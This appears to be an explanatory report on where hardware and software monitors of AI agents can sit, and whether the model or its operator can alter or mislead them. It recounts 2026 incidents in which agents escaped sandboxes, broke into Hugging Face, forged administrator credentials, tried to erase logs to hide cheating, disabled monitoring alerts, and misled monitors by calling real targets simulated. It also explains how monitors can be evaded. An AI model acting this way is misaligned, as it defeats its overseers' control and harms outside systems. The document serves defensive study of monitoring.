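# Can a hardware monitor beneath an AI model be trusted against the model and against its operator?

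## What does it mean for a monitor to sit below what a model can reach?

A monitor observes an AI system and reports on it, and sometimes blocks an action or stops the system. Many monitors are ordinary software, such as a second model that checks the first model's output, or a program that logs the commands an agent issues. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, with little human direction. These monitors often share a machine with the agent they watch, and an agent that gains control of the machine may be able to edit the log or end the monitoring program. Hardware monitoring tries to prevent this by moving the monitor into a deeper part of the machine, or into a separate device, where the agent's commands have no effect.

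Events in the summer of 2026 gave a practical reason to build such monitors. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July, models it was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had broken into real systems during similar tests. They did not need to escape, because a configuration error had given them internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thought "rogue" was the wrong word for OpenAI's agent, because it had pursued its assigned task by cheating. In September, NVIDIA (2026) cited the breakouts as the reason for a new safety platform,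 which includes a monitor, Sentry, on a separate card with its own processors.

### The layers of a server

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing program. The top layer is the prompt, the text that contains the company's instructions, the task and whatever the agent has read so far. The model turns that text into more text, such as a command to search a folder, but it cannot run the command itself. The agent program picks the command out of the model's output and passes it to the operating system, which starts the search. The operating system also decides which files the agent's account may open and keeps programs out of one another's memory.

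In a data centre, the operating system usually runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The hypervisor is the software that creates several virtual machines on one server and divides the real memory and processor time among them. The firmware sits below the hypervisor and consists of small programs that start the hardware and load the software above. The chips are the next layer down. They include general-purpose processors, the graphics processors that do most of a model's arithmetic, network cards, and commonly a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board that lets administrators manage the server remotely. The bottom layer is the cables, the power supply and the building, with its locks and staff. The model and the agent program often run on different servers connected by a network, and each server has its own stack. Either server, together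 with its operating system and administrative software, counts as a host.

A lower layer can normally inspect and change a higher one because it controls the conditions under which the higher one runs. An application runs with the least privilege, and the processor checks each of its memory accesses against limits that the application cannot alter. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits below the application and has the privilege to set those limits. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a hypervisor can likewise read the memory of the operating systems above it because it manages that memory. The layers also start from the bottom up. Code in the chip's read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, which loads another program, which loads the kernel. Each stage can check or alter the next before handing over control.

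This arrangement is old and exists partly for convenience. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) described it in the mainframes of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but the operating system ran without this restriction because it needed access to all of memory. Anderson would have preferred to confine many of the operating system's functions too, but saw no convenient way to do so on most machines.

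There are two exceptions. Some newer processors encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that no software can read, so the hypervisor still manages that memory but can read only ciphertext. The second exception is more troubling for a monitor. A lower layer has to answer requests from above, such as to open a file or send data, and a flaw in the code that answers them can give the higher layer control of the lower one. Anderson listed these service functions among the main points of attack. In its technical account of a July 2026 incident, OpenAI reported that one of its agents gained root access (full administrative control) in the virtual machine beneath the agent's sandbox, the closed environment where it was working. A second agent independently did the same later that night.

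### Four kinds of reach

A model can reach everything it can read, write, run or disable through its permissions, its tools and any flaws it can exploit. Nobody has a full list of those flaws in advance, so a diagram of the layers is not enough to establish what a model can reach. OpenAI gave the agents in its hacking test no direct internet connection, only an internal server, Artifactory, for installing software packages. The agents first used that server to leave messages for one another, then exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in it to get onto the internet.

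A model can also reach a monitor in several ways, and a monitor may withstand some but not others. Most obviously, the model may be able to change the monitor by rewriting its code, rules or records. Being able to read the monitor does less visible harm, but a model that knows the rules can look for conduct they don't cover. A model may also be able to disable the monitor by ending its program, cutting off its power or data, or overloading it. Overloading it may need no special permission. In early July, the volume of agent activity alone put Artifactory out of service.

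A model can still influence the monitor's verdict through the data the monitor examines. Suppose a monitor runs on a separate computer and receives a copy of an agent's messages over a one-way link. The agent cannot write to that computer or switch it off, and has never seen the monitor's rules. The monitor is meant to raise an alarm when the agent attacks a real company. The agent writes that a real company is fictional and part of an exercise, then attacks it. Every message arrives intact and the monitor runs as designed, but it raises no alarm because its only information about the company is the agent's description.

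Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of its own incidents. In the most serious one, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the harm as unreal. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and a different set, which can block actions live, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal evidence, so a model can apparently mislead a monitor without trying to. These were all software monitors, but running the ones that missed the incident on a separate chip would not have helped, since they would have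 read the same text and presumably reached the same verdict.

By contrast, some of OpenAI's models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automatic grader would not detect their cheating. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors received. In that respect the records were out of the models' reach. This protection is useful, but it guarantees only that the monitor receives what the model actually wrote.

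### Anderson's three requirements

Computer security has had a standard for such mechanisms since the first volume of Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) set out the concept of a reference monitor. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Its existing defence was a barrier around the machine and all its users, which does nothing against a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can turn the computer itself into a tool of attack. An AI agent with a command line is in much the same position as such a user.

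Whenever a user's program tries to use data, a device or another program, a reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The list can be a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson required that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

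Anderson's second volume counts alteration by hand, as well as by a program, as tampering. Under its rule about exceptions, any programs exempt from the check become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small. They must be small because a mechanism nobody can fully verify gives no basis for certifying the system. Trying to break in is no substitute for that verification. Anderson pointed out that a team of friendly attackers can reveal flaws, but that if it finds none, the system's security is unknown. (The study's panel knew of no such team that had yet failed.) The same caution applies to any report that a monitor has survived attack by a capable model.

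Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept users' programs within bounds, but most of the operating system ran with the bounds check suspended, so the check was not always in force. The whole operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Attackers had also penetrated it in several exercises, so it was not tamper-proof.

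The test carries over to AI monitors with some adjustment. Resistance to tampering means protecting the monitor from being changed or switched off. Constant invocation means that every route by which a model can act must pass through the monitor. A monitor on a network card can meet that condition for traffic through the card, but not for activity inside the server.

Smallness is a property of the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Each claim has its own TCB. If the claim is that an agent cannot alter a monitor inside the hypervisor, the TCB includes the hypervisor, the firmware and the processor, but not the operating system above them, which the agent may control completely. Moving the monitor onto a separate card can remove the server's hypervisor from the TCB, but it adds the card's own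 processors, firmware and software, which are substantial and must also be verified. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, NVIDIA presented its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors that can inspect a server's traffic, as the trusted part of the platform and, in the words of ServeTheHome, "a server in front of the server".

Anderson's requirements fit less well where a monitor has to exercise judgement. The 1972 mechanism looked up an entry in a table, and nothing a user's program wrote about its purposes could change that entry. A monitor that decides whether an agent's conduct is harmful has to interpret what the agent writes and does. If it uses a language model to do this, no current method can test it completely. So a monitor could be tamper-proof and always in force, yet still be influenced through the data it interprets.

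The study also assumed that users were reliably identified, the machine was physically protected, communications were protected and the hardware worked. It considered attacks by a malicious user, but not by the organisation that owned the computer.

### Who runs the machine

The Air Force both owned its computer and depended on the computer's security. With AI systems, different parties often fill those roles. The operator owns or administers the host, and may be an AI company or a cloud provider. The hardware vendor designs the chips and usually supplies their firmware. The relying party depends on the monitor's report without controlling the machine, and may be a user, an auditor, a regulator or another state. One company can fill more than one of these roles. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* remarked that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware the agents run on and the system that monitors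 them, while the operator sets the policies for what the agents may do. An outside regulator who relied on that monitor would be relying on the operator's choice of rules.

How much this matters depends on the operator. An honest operator wants the monitor to work and runs it competently, so the model is the main remaining adversary. A careless operator also wants it to work but makes mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and in its incidents an outside partner had got that configuration wrong. OpenAI's mistake was in how it responded to an alert. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the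 run, and the break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. Putting the monitoring tool on a separate chip would not have changed their advice.

A malicious operator wants the monitor to give a false report. For example, a company might have promised a regulator not to train models beyond a certain size but intend to train them anyway. Such an operator has time, privacy and physical possession of the hardware, and can probably buy identical machines to practise on. Gloria Z expects extreme pressure to cheat on any international agreement that restricts the development of dangerous AI.

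An operator with no wish to cheat may still be coerced. A government may compel it, or intruders may have taken over its administrative accounts. On such a coerced host, everything the operator controls may work against the check. The operator's good intentions and clean record give the relying party little assurance, because someone else is giving the orders.

Whether a monitor can be trusted against its operator is also a political question. Mother Jones argued that NVIDIA's platform was in effect being presented as an alternative to regulation, which would leave AI companies to police themselves. A company can sensibly buy a monitor to contain its own agents even if it can switch the monitor off, but that ability matters a great deal if the monitor is meant to replace outside oversight.

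There are therefore two claims to examine: that the model cannot alter or mislead the monitor, and that the machine's operator cannot. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the model and the operator start with different access. The model starts in the upper layers with limited permissions and has to work down through software. The operator already controls the lower layers. It installs the firmware, sets the monitor's policy, has the administrators' passwords and can open the case.

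If a capable model spends a month trying to break out of a hypervisor and fails, that is some evidence that the hypervisor can contain the model, subject to Anderson's caution, but no evidence that it is secure against an administrator, who could restart the server with a different hypervisor. Security against the operator doesn't imply security against the model either. A sealed device that no employee can open or reconfigure might still accept an agent's false claim that its target is fictional. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware of what code a machine has loaded, would then show only that the right monitor was running when the agent misled it.

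The claims overlap because a model can acquire an administrator's powers. During OpenAI's tests, agents forged an administrator's credential for Artifactory and then gained full administrative control of a cluster of servers in the company's cloud. Such an agent still cannot swap a card or attach a probe to a circuit board unless it persuades a person to do so. But if administrators can reconfigure a monitor over the network, an agent with an administrator's credentials can too, however deep in the machine the monitor sits.

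## Where can a monitor be placed, and what does each place let it see?

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a software build, the automated process that turns source code into a finished program. The build fails because it cannot download a component. While looking for the cause, the agent finds a 4-kilobyte file of credentials for the company's cloud account and copies it over an encrypted connection to a server outside the company, which the task did not require. A web page the agent read may have contained a hidden instruction to steal the file, or the agent may have sent a public debugging service a whole folder that happened to contain it. A good monitor would catch the copying and, ideally, help someone work out which of these happened.

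The model and the agent program run on different servers here, so copying the file takes two steps. The model's server sends back the command as text, called a tool call. The agent's server then runs the command, which sends the file out of the company. A monitor's position along this route determines what it records.

### The prompt, the agent program and the sandbox

The prompt is the highest position and the easiest to use. The company can instruct the model to leave credentials alone and to report anything unusual it does, which makes the model its own monitor. In the example, the record would be the model's closing summary. The model might mention the upload there, or write only that the build now works. It can leave anything out, and an attacker can instruct it to do so through hidden text on a web page. Self-reports are meant for a cooperative model that makes mistakes or meets a case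 nobody foresaw, and they offer very little protection against a deceptive one.

The agent program handles every tool call and can log each one. Its log would show, in nearly plain words, the command to send the credentials file to a particular address. A reviewer who compares the log with the task can see that repairing a build did not require the upload. If the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the log can include that too, and the reviewer may learn why the upload happened. The log is less clear if the agent writes a script and then runs it, since the second tool call may show only that a script ran.

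A bigger weakness is that the agent program often runs on the same machine as the agent's commands. An agent with enough permissions can edit the log or stop the program, and so can the company's engineers. A monitor in the agent program is therefore best suited to a model that makes mistakes or cheats but doesn't tamper with its monitoring. However, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during two coding tasks.

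The operating system carries out the command, so a monitor there records what the script did. Its log would show that a program opened the credentials file, read 4 kilobytes, and then opened a connection to an outside address. The log would not include the task or the reasoning. The sandbox around an agent usually works at this level too, and it can block actions as well as record them. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, runs agents in isolated environments and enforces the owner's rules on files, networks and processes, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. These monitors are meant for agents with ordinary permissions. An agent that gains root access, as two of OpenAI's did in July, can change them.

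### The hypervisor, the TEE and the management firmware

A monitor in the hypervisor has access to the virtual machine's memory, disk and network requests. In the example, it would record that the machine read certain disk blocks and then sent about 6 kilobytes to an outside address (the file plus the data needed to set up and address the connection). To find out that the blocks belonged to a credentials file, it would have to reconstruct the operating system's data structures from raw memory. It might also capture the file's contents before the agent's server encrypts them, if it reads memory at the right moment. This placement is meant for cases where an agent has taken over its operating system. The operator's administrators can still change the hypervisor, and so can an agent that breaks out of the virtual machine.

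A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. Unlike the other positions, it protects a monitor but gives it no view of the agent's activity. The monitor receives only what other software passes in, unless the agent also runs inside the TEE. If the agent program passes in its tool calls, the record is the same plain sentence as before, but out of the administrators' reach. If any software drops the tool call on the way, there is no record of it. TEEs are meant for cloud operators whose customers do not want to trust the operator's staff, but they also protect against an agent that controls the host. Those who can alter the monitor are mainly its developers and the processor vendor, and a remote party can check which code has loaded.

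Management firmware runs on the BMC and typically tracks temperatures, fan speeds, power draw, restarts and firmware versions. During the theft, these readings would look normal. The firmware is designed to detect hardware faults and intruders who tamper with the software that starts the machine, and it would be well placed to detect that someone had restarted the server with a different hypervisor. It can also cut the power, so it can be used to stop an agent that another monitor has caught. Anyone with the management password can reconfigure it, and the vendor can change it through an update.

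### The network card, the accelerator and equipment outside

A DPU inspects the traffic that passes through it, so its record depends on which cable it serves. The upload passes through a DPU on the agent server's link to the internet. Help Net Security reported that in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD design, the BlueField-4 card that runs the monitor Sentry sits instead between the agent and its model. That path carries their conversation, including the tool call for the upload. If the card can decrypt the conversation, it can hold nearly the same record as the agent program, on a separate processor. Otherwise it records only a time, two addresses and a number of bytes. Sentry is designed to defend against an agent that controls the host's operating system, and it can quarantine and stop such an agent. The vendor and anyone with the card's administrative credentials can alter the monitor.

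*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers what accelerators (graphics processors and similar chips) could report to a regulator or auditor: how much computation a developer used, how many accelerators it connected together, and where they are. Some of this might need only new firmware that builds on existing security features. In the example, the chips would count the operations used to write the tool call, and the count would be similar for any other reply of about the same length. The credentials file might never pass through the chips. These mechanisms are also meant for a different adversary, an operator that misreports its computing, and O'Gara and colleagues want them to withstand physical attack by well-resourced parties, potentially including states.

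The last position is outside the server. A network tap copies the signals on a cable, and a power meter measures the electricity a server or a whole room draws. The tap would record about 6 kilobytes leaving for an outside address. The power meter would not detect the transfer, because sending so small a file makes no noticeable difference to a server's consumption. A regulator or another state, rather than the operator, could own this equipment, seal it and take it away for inspection, so it is meant mainly for cases where the relying party does not trust the operator.

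| Position | What it observes | Who can alter it | Adversary it is meant for | Its record of the copied file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the model reports about itself | The model; anyone whose text it reads | None: a cooperative model that makes mistakes | "Build repaired", perhaps with a mention of the upload |
| Agent program | Tool calls, their results, written reasoning | An agent that controls its own machine; the operator | A model that errs or cheats but leaves the monitor alone | "Send the credentials file to this address" |
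| Operating system or sandbox | Programs, files opened, connections | An agent with root access; the operator | An agent with ordinary permissions | A program read the credentials file, then connected to an outside address |
| Hypervisor | The virtual machine's memory, disk and network requests | An agent that breaks out of the virtual machine; the operator | An agent that controls its operating system | The machine read certain disk blocks and sent about 6 kilobytes |
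| TEE | Whatever software passes in, or all activity inside it | Authors of the monitor's code; the processor vendor | The operator's administrators; an agent that controls the host | The tool call in plain words, if it arrives |
| Management firmware | Temperature, power, restarts, firmware versions | Holders of the management password; the vendor | Intruders who tamper with the startup software | A healthy server |
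| DPU | Traffic through the card | Holders of the card's credentials; the vendor | An agent that controls the host's operating system | With keys, the tool call or the file; without keys, addresses and a byte count |
| Accelerator circuits | Operations, links between chips, possibly location | The vendor; anyone able to tamper with the chip | An operator that misreports its computing, up to a state | A burst of arithmetic like any other |
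| Taps and meters outside | Signals on the cable; electricity use | Whoever has custody of the equipment | The operator | About 6 kilobytes to an outside address; no change in power |

### The semantic gap

Going down the table, the records in the last column mostly become harder to interpret, changing from sentences to numbers. Security engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the raw data a low-level monitor collects and the meaning that has to be inferred from them. The third column shows that the monitor also generally becomes harder to alter, as the agent needs more skill and eventually a human accomplice. Choosing a position is difficult mainly because of this trade-off between a record that is easy to interpret and a monitor that is hard to alter.

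The gap matters because harmless events can leave the same low-level record as harmful ones. A software build may open hundreds of connections to outside servers to fetch components and upload logs. A tap that records 6 kilobytes going out cannot distinguish the credentials file from that traffic by size. It could either raise no alarms or raise one at every upload, and staff would soon ignore those.

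One way around this is to use a rule that needs no interpretation. If the company lists the few servers that its builds may contact, a simple device can block traffic to all others without reading its contents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the extreme case. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers that cut off the entire cluster. On such a cluster, any message to the outside is a violation, whatever it contains. These restrictions make agents less useful, because an agent that repairs builds, answers email or researches a question needs to reach many servers. Some of the approved servers will also accept uploads.

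Almost all internet traffic is encrypted between its two ends, so a monitor in the middle collects only addresses, sizes and times. To read the contents, the monitor must hold the keys or sit where the data is unencrypted. A company can arrange this by making its agents connect to the monitor, which decrypts the traffic, inspects it and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. But the monitor can then read every secret sent through it, which makes it a good target for thieves. And if an agent encrypts a file before sending it, decrypting the connection reveals only more ciphertext.

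A TEE can create the same problem inside the server. If a customer puts an agent's whole virtual machine in a TEE to keep the cloud operator from reading its data, the customer also shuts out any monitor in the hypervisor.

How much the gap matters depends on what the relying party wants to know. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A counter on the accelerator comes close to measuring this directly, and a regulator would learn little more from the text of every prompt. That text would be more useful for learning about the credentials file, because even a perfect count of operations contains no information about it.

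### OpenAI's case for the upper layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that relies mainly on the agent's own words and the model's internal activity. It has four stages, which OpenAI calls layers 0 to 3, numbered by order of review and not by depth in the machine. The early stages use little computing power on each case, and the later ones use more on the few that remain.

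Layer 0 consists of activation probes. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between its input and its output, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in them that tend to accompany a certain behaviour. The raw numbers mean nothing to a person, so a good probe closes some of the semantic gap automatically. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, or cheat to get a high score, and describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. OpenAI sets its probes to flag as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. It is still assessing whether they pick up unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also forwards a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag.

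At layer 1, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools. Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer: frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its best models by trial and reward, and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses earlier work to free up space, and that OpenAI is moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes. Checks that frequent could interrupt a long break-in. But a 4-kilobyte file would be copied out in under a second, and the reviewer could then only prompt the company to change its keys.

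If the reviewer flags something, a layer 2 investigating agent can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses one kind of investigator for security incidents that may need a response and another for behaviour that researchers should study. For the most sensitive work, layer 3 then compares the transcript with network logs and other system records before deciding whether to alert a person. In the credentials example, the transcript might describe the upload of a build log while the sandbox's record showed a different file. An investigator would need both to notice the discrepancy, so even this system depends partly on evidence collected lower in the stack.

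OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The security team's alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A monitor that only counted bytes would probably have done worse, because the agents got out through a server that normally fetched packages.

The replay is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident, and recorded agents cannot react to a monitor. The result also depends on the monitors being switched on, and OpenAI acknowledged that the incident began in hacking evaluations where its misalignment monitors were not running. The replay also cannot show what staff would have done with the alert. In June, responders looked at a warning about the same kind of activity and let the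 run continue.

An incident in September is better evidence, because it was live and nobody knew the outcome in advance. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today says OpenAI had misconfigured DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and the model got out through it. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the containment. But this is a single case, and OpenAI has published no detection rates, so it is hard to say how many similar incidents the monitors would miss.

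Reading everything an agent writes also creates practical problems. False alarms are common enough that only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour. Other alerts wait for working hours, except those for internal Codex use, which are switched off. Privacy limits monitoring of outside customers. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review these customers' flagged cases, and the monitor may have less context when a customer's contract forbids OpenAI to retain data.

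Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, also found flaws in an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system that could have let agents escape monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR also used AI models to analyse the Hugging Face incident, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed those models. A byte counter avoids this problem because it doesn't interpret an agent's explanations and so can't be misled by them.

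Monitors in the upper positions have an advantage largely because they can read the model's written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors that read this reasoning do better in practical settings than monitors that see only actions. It also warned that the benefit may be fragile. Training can teach a model to hide its intentions, and OpenAI has seen agents keep cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI therefore does not lower a model's reward when a training sample sets off a monitor.

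The benefit may already be shrinking. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI on a decline in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra. If future models show similar declines, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its current system can detect many kinds of misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. A reviewer without the reasoning would still have the task and the tool calls. In the credentials example, those are probably enough to notice the upload but may not be enough to tell a theft from a careless request for help.

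## How do current designs keep the monitor out of the model's reach?

A monitor that reads an agent's tool calls collects good evidence, but it often runs on the agent's own machine, where a capable agent can stop it. NVIDIA's platform collects much the same evidence from a separate card, and operators can already install parts of it. Guillotine, a proposal from computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, would require redesigning the server's processor and has not been built. Two other designs put a small circuit inside the accelerator. One is a kill switch from a Princeton thesis. The other, BARE-AI, detects tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Their designers have tested both, but not in a manufactured chip.

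### NVIDIA's OpenShell and Sentry

Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* reports that OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software on the host, denies an agent all access by default. The owner's rules then grant specific permissions. In an example from Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, an agent may read from an approved service but not write to it. OpenShell enforces these rules from outside the agent's process, so an agent cannot remove them by changing its own settings. In NVIDIA's adversarial test, no agent managed a forbidden write. But an agent with root access could presumably still change OpenShell itself.

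NVIDIA designed Sentry for that case. It runs on a BlueField-4 DPU, the card that carries the server's outside traffic. NVIDIA puts one in every compute and storage unit of its Vera Rubin systems, and expects the card's monitoring to keep working after an attacker takes over the host. The arrangement comes from cloud computing, where a customer who rents a whole server controls its operating system, so the provider has to enforce its own rules from somewhere the customer cannot touch. According to NVIDIA, providers already run their control software on BlueField cards for this reason. An agent with root access is in much the same position as that customer.

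The agent that is repairing a software build is about to copy a credentials file to an outside server. The agent program starts each step by sending the conversation so far to the model. This request has to pass through the card, which sits on the server's only path to the model. DOCA Tower, a proxy on the card, intercepts the agent's traffic, which the agent sends as if no proxy were there. Tower ends the encrypted connection on the card so it can read the request. It then applies the operator's rules through Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that decides whether a request complies with a written policy (NVIDIA, 2026). Sentry can also check which agent is making the request and what authority a person has delegated to it.

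The model replies with the command that uploads the credentials file. Tower inspects traffic in both directions, so it can catch the theft before the command runs. A simple rule might be enough, such as one that blocks any command containing an unapproved address. But a fixed rule will probably miss a script that assembles the address from pieces. For such cases, Sentry can use specialised AI models that look for changes in an agent's behaviour. They can work inline, holding each message until they have checked it, or out of band, letting the message through before the check is complete. Inline checking would slow every step, but a 4-kilobyte file would probably finish uploading before an out-of-band check was done.

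Suppose the reply gets through and the agent program runs the command. A process starts on the host, opens the credentials file and connects to the outside server. Only the connection sends anything through the card, but another program on the card, DOCA Argus, can find evidence of all three steps in the host's memory. Argus uses direct memory access, which lets a network card read and write a server's memory without help from the main processor. To interpret the raw bytes, Argus loads a map of how the host's kernel arranges its tables of processes, files and connections, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*. An administrator who prepares this map by hand has to redo it after each kernel update.

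The map closes much of the semantic gap. With it, Argus can list processes with their command lines, hashes of the programs they run, open files, and connections with byte counts. In the example, it could report a new process, a new file handle and a new connection, but these are routine events that a software build produces by the thousand. Argus reserves its high-severity alerts for stronger signs of an attack, such as a hidden process, a program that was not part of the original software image, or a reverse shell (a command line that someone controls from a remote machine). It also raises one when a program from the original image runs with unexpected arguments. This last alert suits a web server that does the same thing all day, but an agent that improvises its commands would probably trigger it constantly.

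Argus scans memory at intervals the operator sets, so it could miss a process that starts and finishes between two scans. It also depends on data from the host, which is a problem if the host is hostile.

The upload then leaves the server through the card, which gives Tower another chance to block it. Here Sentry can combine its two kinds of evidence in a rule that allows a connection only if it comes from an approved program whose hash shows it is unaltered. Such a rule would stop an agent that had downloaded its own upload tool, but not one that used a standard tool already in the image.

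If Sentry finds a violation, it can quarantine the agent by cutting off its communications, which NVIDIA says takes milliseconds. The agent program cannot choose its next action once it is cut off from the model. A script already running on the server could continue, but it could not send files over the network if the card had blocked network access too. The card keeps a tamper-evident record for investigators.

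The parts of the platform are at different stages. OpenShell 0.1.0 is available as open-source software, and Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* notes that it can be extended to other makers' hardware. Argus predates the platform, and NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), published in January, explained how to deploy it on the previous generation of cards. Argus 3.1.0 supported only x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make. NVIDIA's Vera processors are Arm designs, so Sentry needs a later version of Argus. Sentry as a whole is an optional reference design that operators and server makers can build from. The milliseconds figure describes how quickly the card can act on a verdict, and Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect everything an agent should not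 do.

### What does not cross the card

A large AI server usually connects to two networks. The first, called north-south, links the server to users, applications and storage through the BlueField card. The second, called east-west, links the server's accelerators to those in other servers. It needs far more speed and runs through separate network cards, NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 SuperNICs.

NVIDIA writes that the DPU now "controls all network I/O to and from the compute node". According to the same document, the DPU does this by programming the SuperNICs over a dedicated connection that the host cannot use, and the SuperNICs then enforce those settings on the traffic. The DPU does not inspect everything, because data goes from one accelerator to another without passing through it. WWT, a company that installs such systems, confirms that data bypasses the DPU on InfiniBand, a type of network common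 in training clusters. Argus can still pick up some metadata about that traffic from the host's kernel. The accelerators within a rack also exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct links between chips, which use no network card.

So the card can prevent two servers from connecting, but it cannot read what their accelerators send each other. This matters much more for training, where accelerators continually exchange updates to the model's weights, than for the build-repair agent, whose conversation with its model crosses the card. An auditor would learn little about what a cluster was training from the traffic visible to the card.

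Anderson's requirement that every action pass through the monitor therefore holds only for some kinds of action, and only while the wiring stays as designed. If an operator adds another network connection to the server for convenience, traffic can reach the model without passing through the card.

### Guillotine's separate processors

Sentry leaves the host's processor unchanged. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) focuses on redesigning the processor, because the adversary is a malicious model that studies its sandbox for ways out. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the virtual machines it contains share processor cores, the units that execute instructions. Each leaves traces in shared parts such as caches, which store recently used data. A program can sometimes infer what the hypervisor has been doing by timing its own memory accesses. Security researchers call this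 a side channel, and have used such channels to steal secrets from real processors.

Guillotine removes the sharing by giving the hypervisor its own cores and memory. The cores that run the model have no electrical connection to that memory, so no software flaw could let the model read it directly. Only the hypervisor cores can control the model cores, and not the reverse. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, examine and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, erase its caches or cut its power. It can also fix which parts of memory contain executable code, so that the model cannot add new code to improve itself. This last measure would presumably not stop a script run by an existing interpreter, because the processor treats the script as data.

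The model's cores also cannot contact any device directly. To send data over the network, for example, the model writes a request to a small region of memory shared with the hypervisor, then signals a hypervisor core. That core checks the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the network card itself and writes the result back. Mickens and colleagues call each of these channels a port, and the hypervisor grants ports one device at a time. The hardware limits how often the model can signal, so it cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.

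This meets Anderson's requirement of constant invocation more fully than a network card can, because it covers storage and accelerators as well as the network. It may also make a model more expensive to run. Servers often let a virtual machine use a network card directly for speed, and Guillotine forbids this. A language model uses its accelerators for every word it writes, and each of those requests would have to go through a hypervisor core. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would raise running costs, but give no measurements. They suggest that the law could compensate companies that use Guillotine by reducing their liability.

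Anderson also wanted the mechanism to be small enough to verify. Guillotine's hypervisor can be simpler than an ordinary one because it does not divide cores among several guests or simulate devices for them. Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor is free of certain errors, like the one for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. However, the TCB also includes a detector that decides whether the model is misbehaving, and Guillotine treats this detector as a black box. If the model misled the detector, even a perfectly verified hypervisor would act on the wrong result.

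When the detector raises an alarm, a control console can move the model through six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the usual checks |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more of them |
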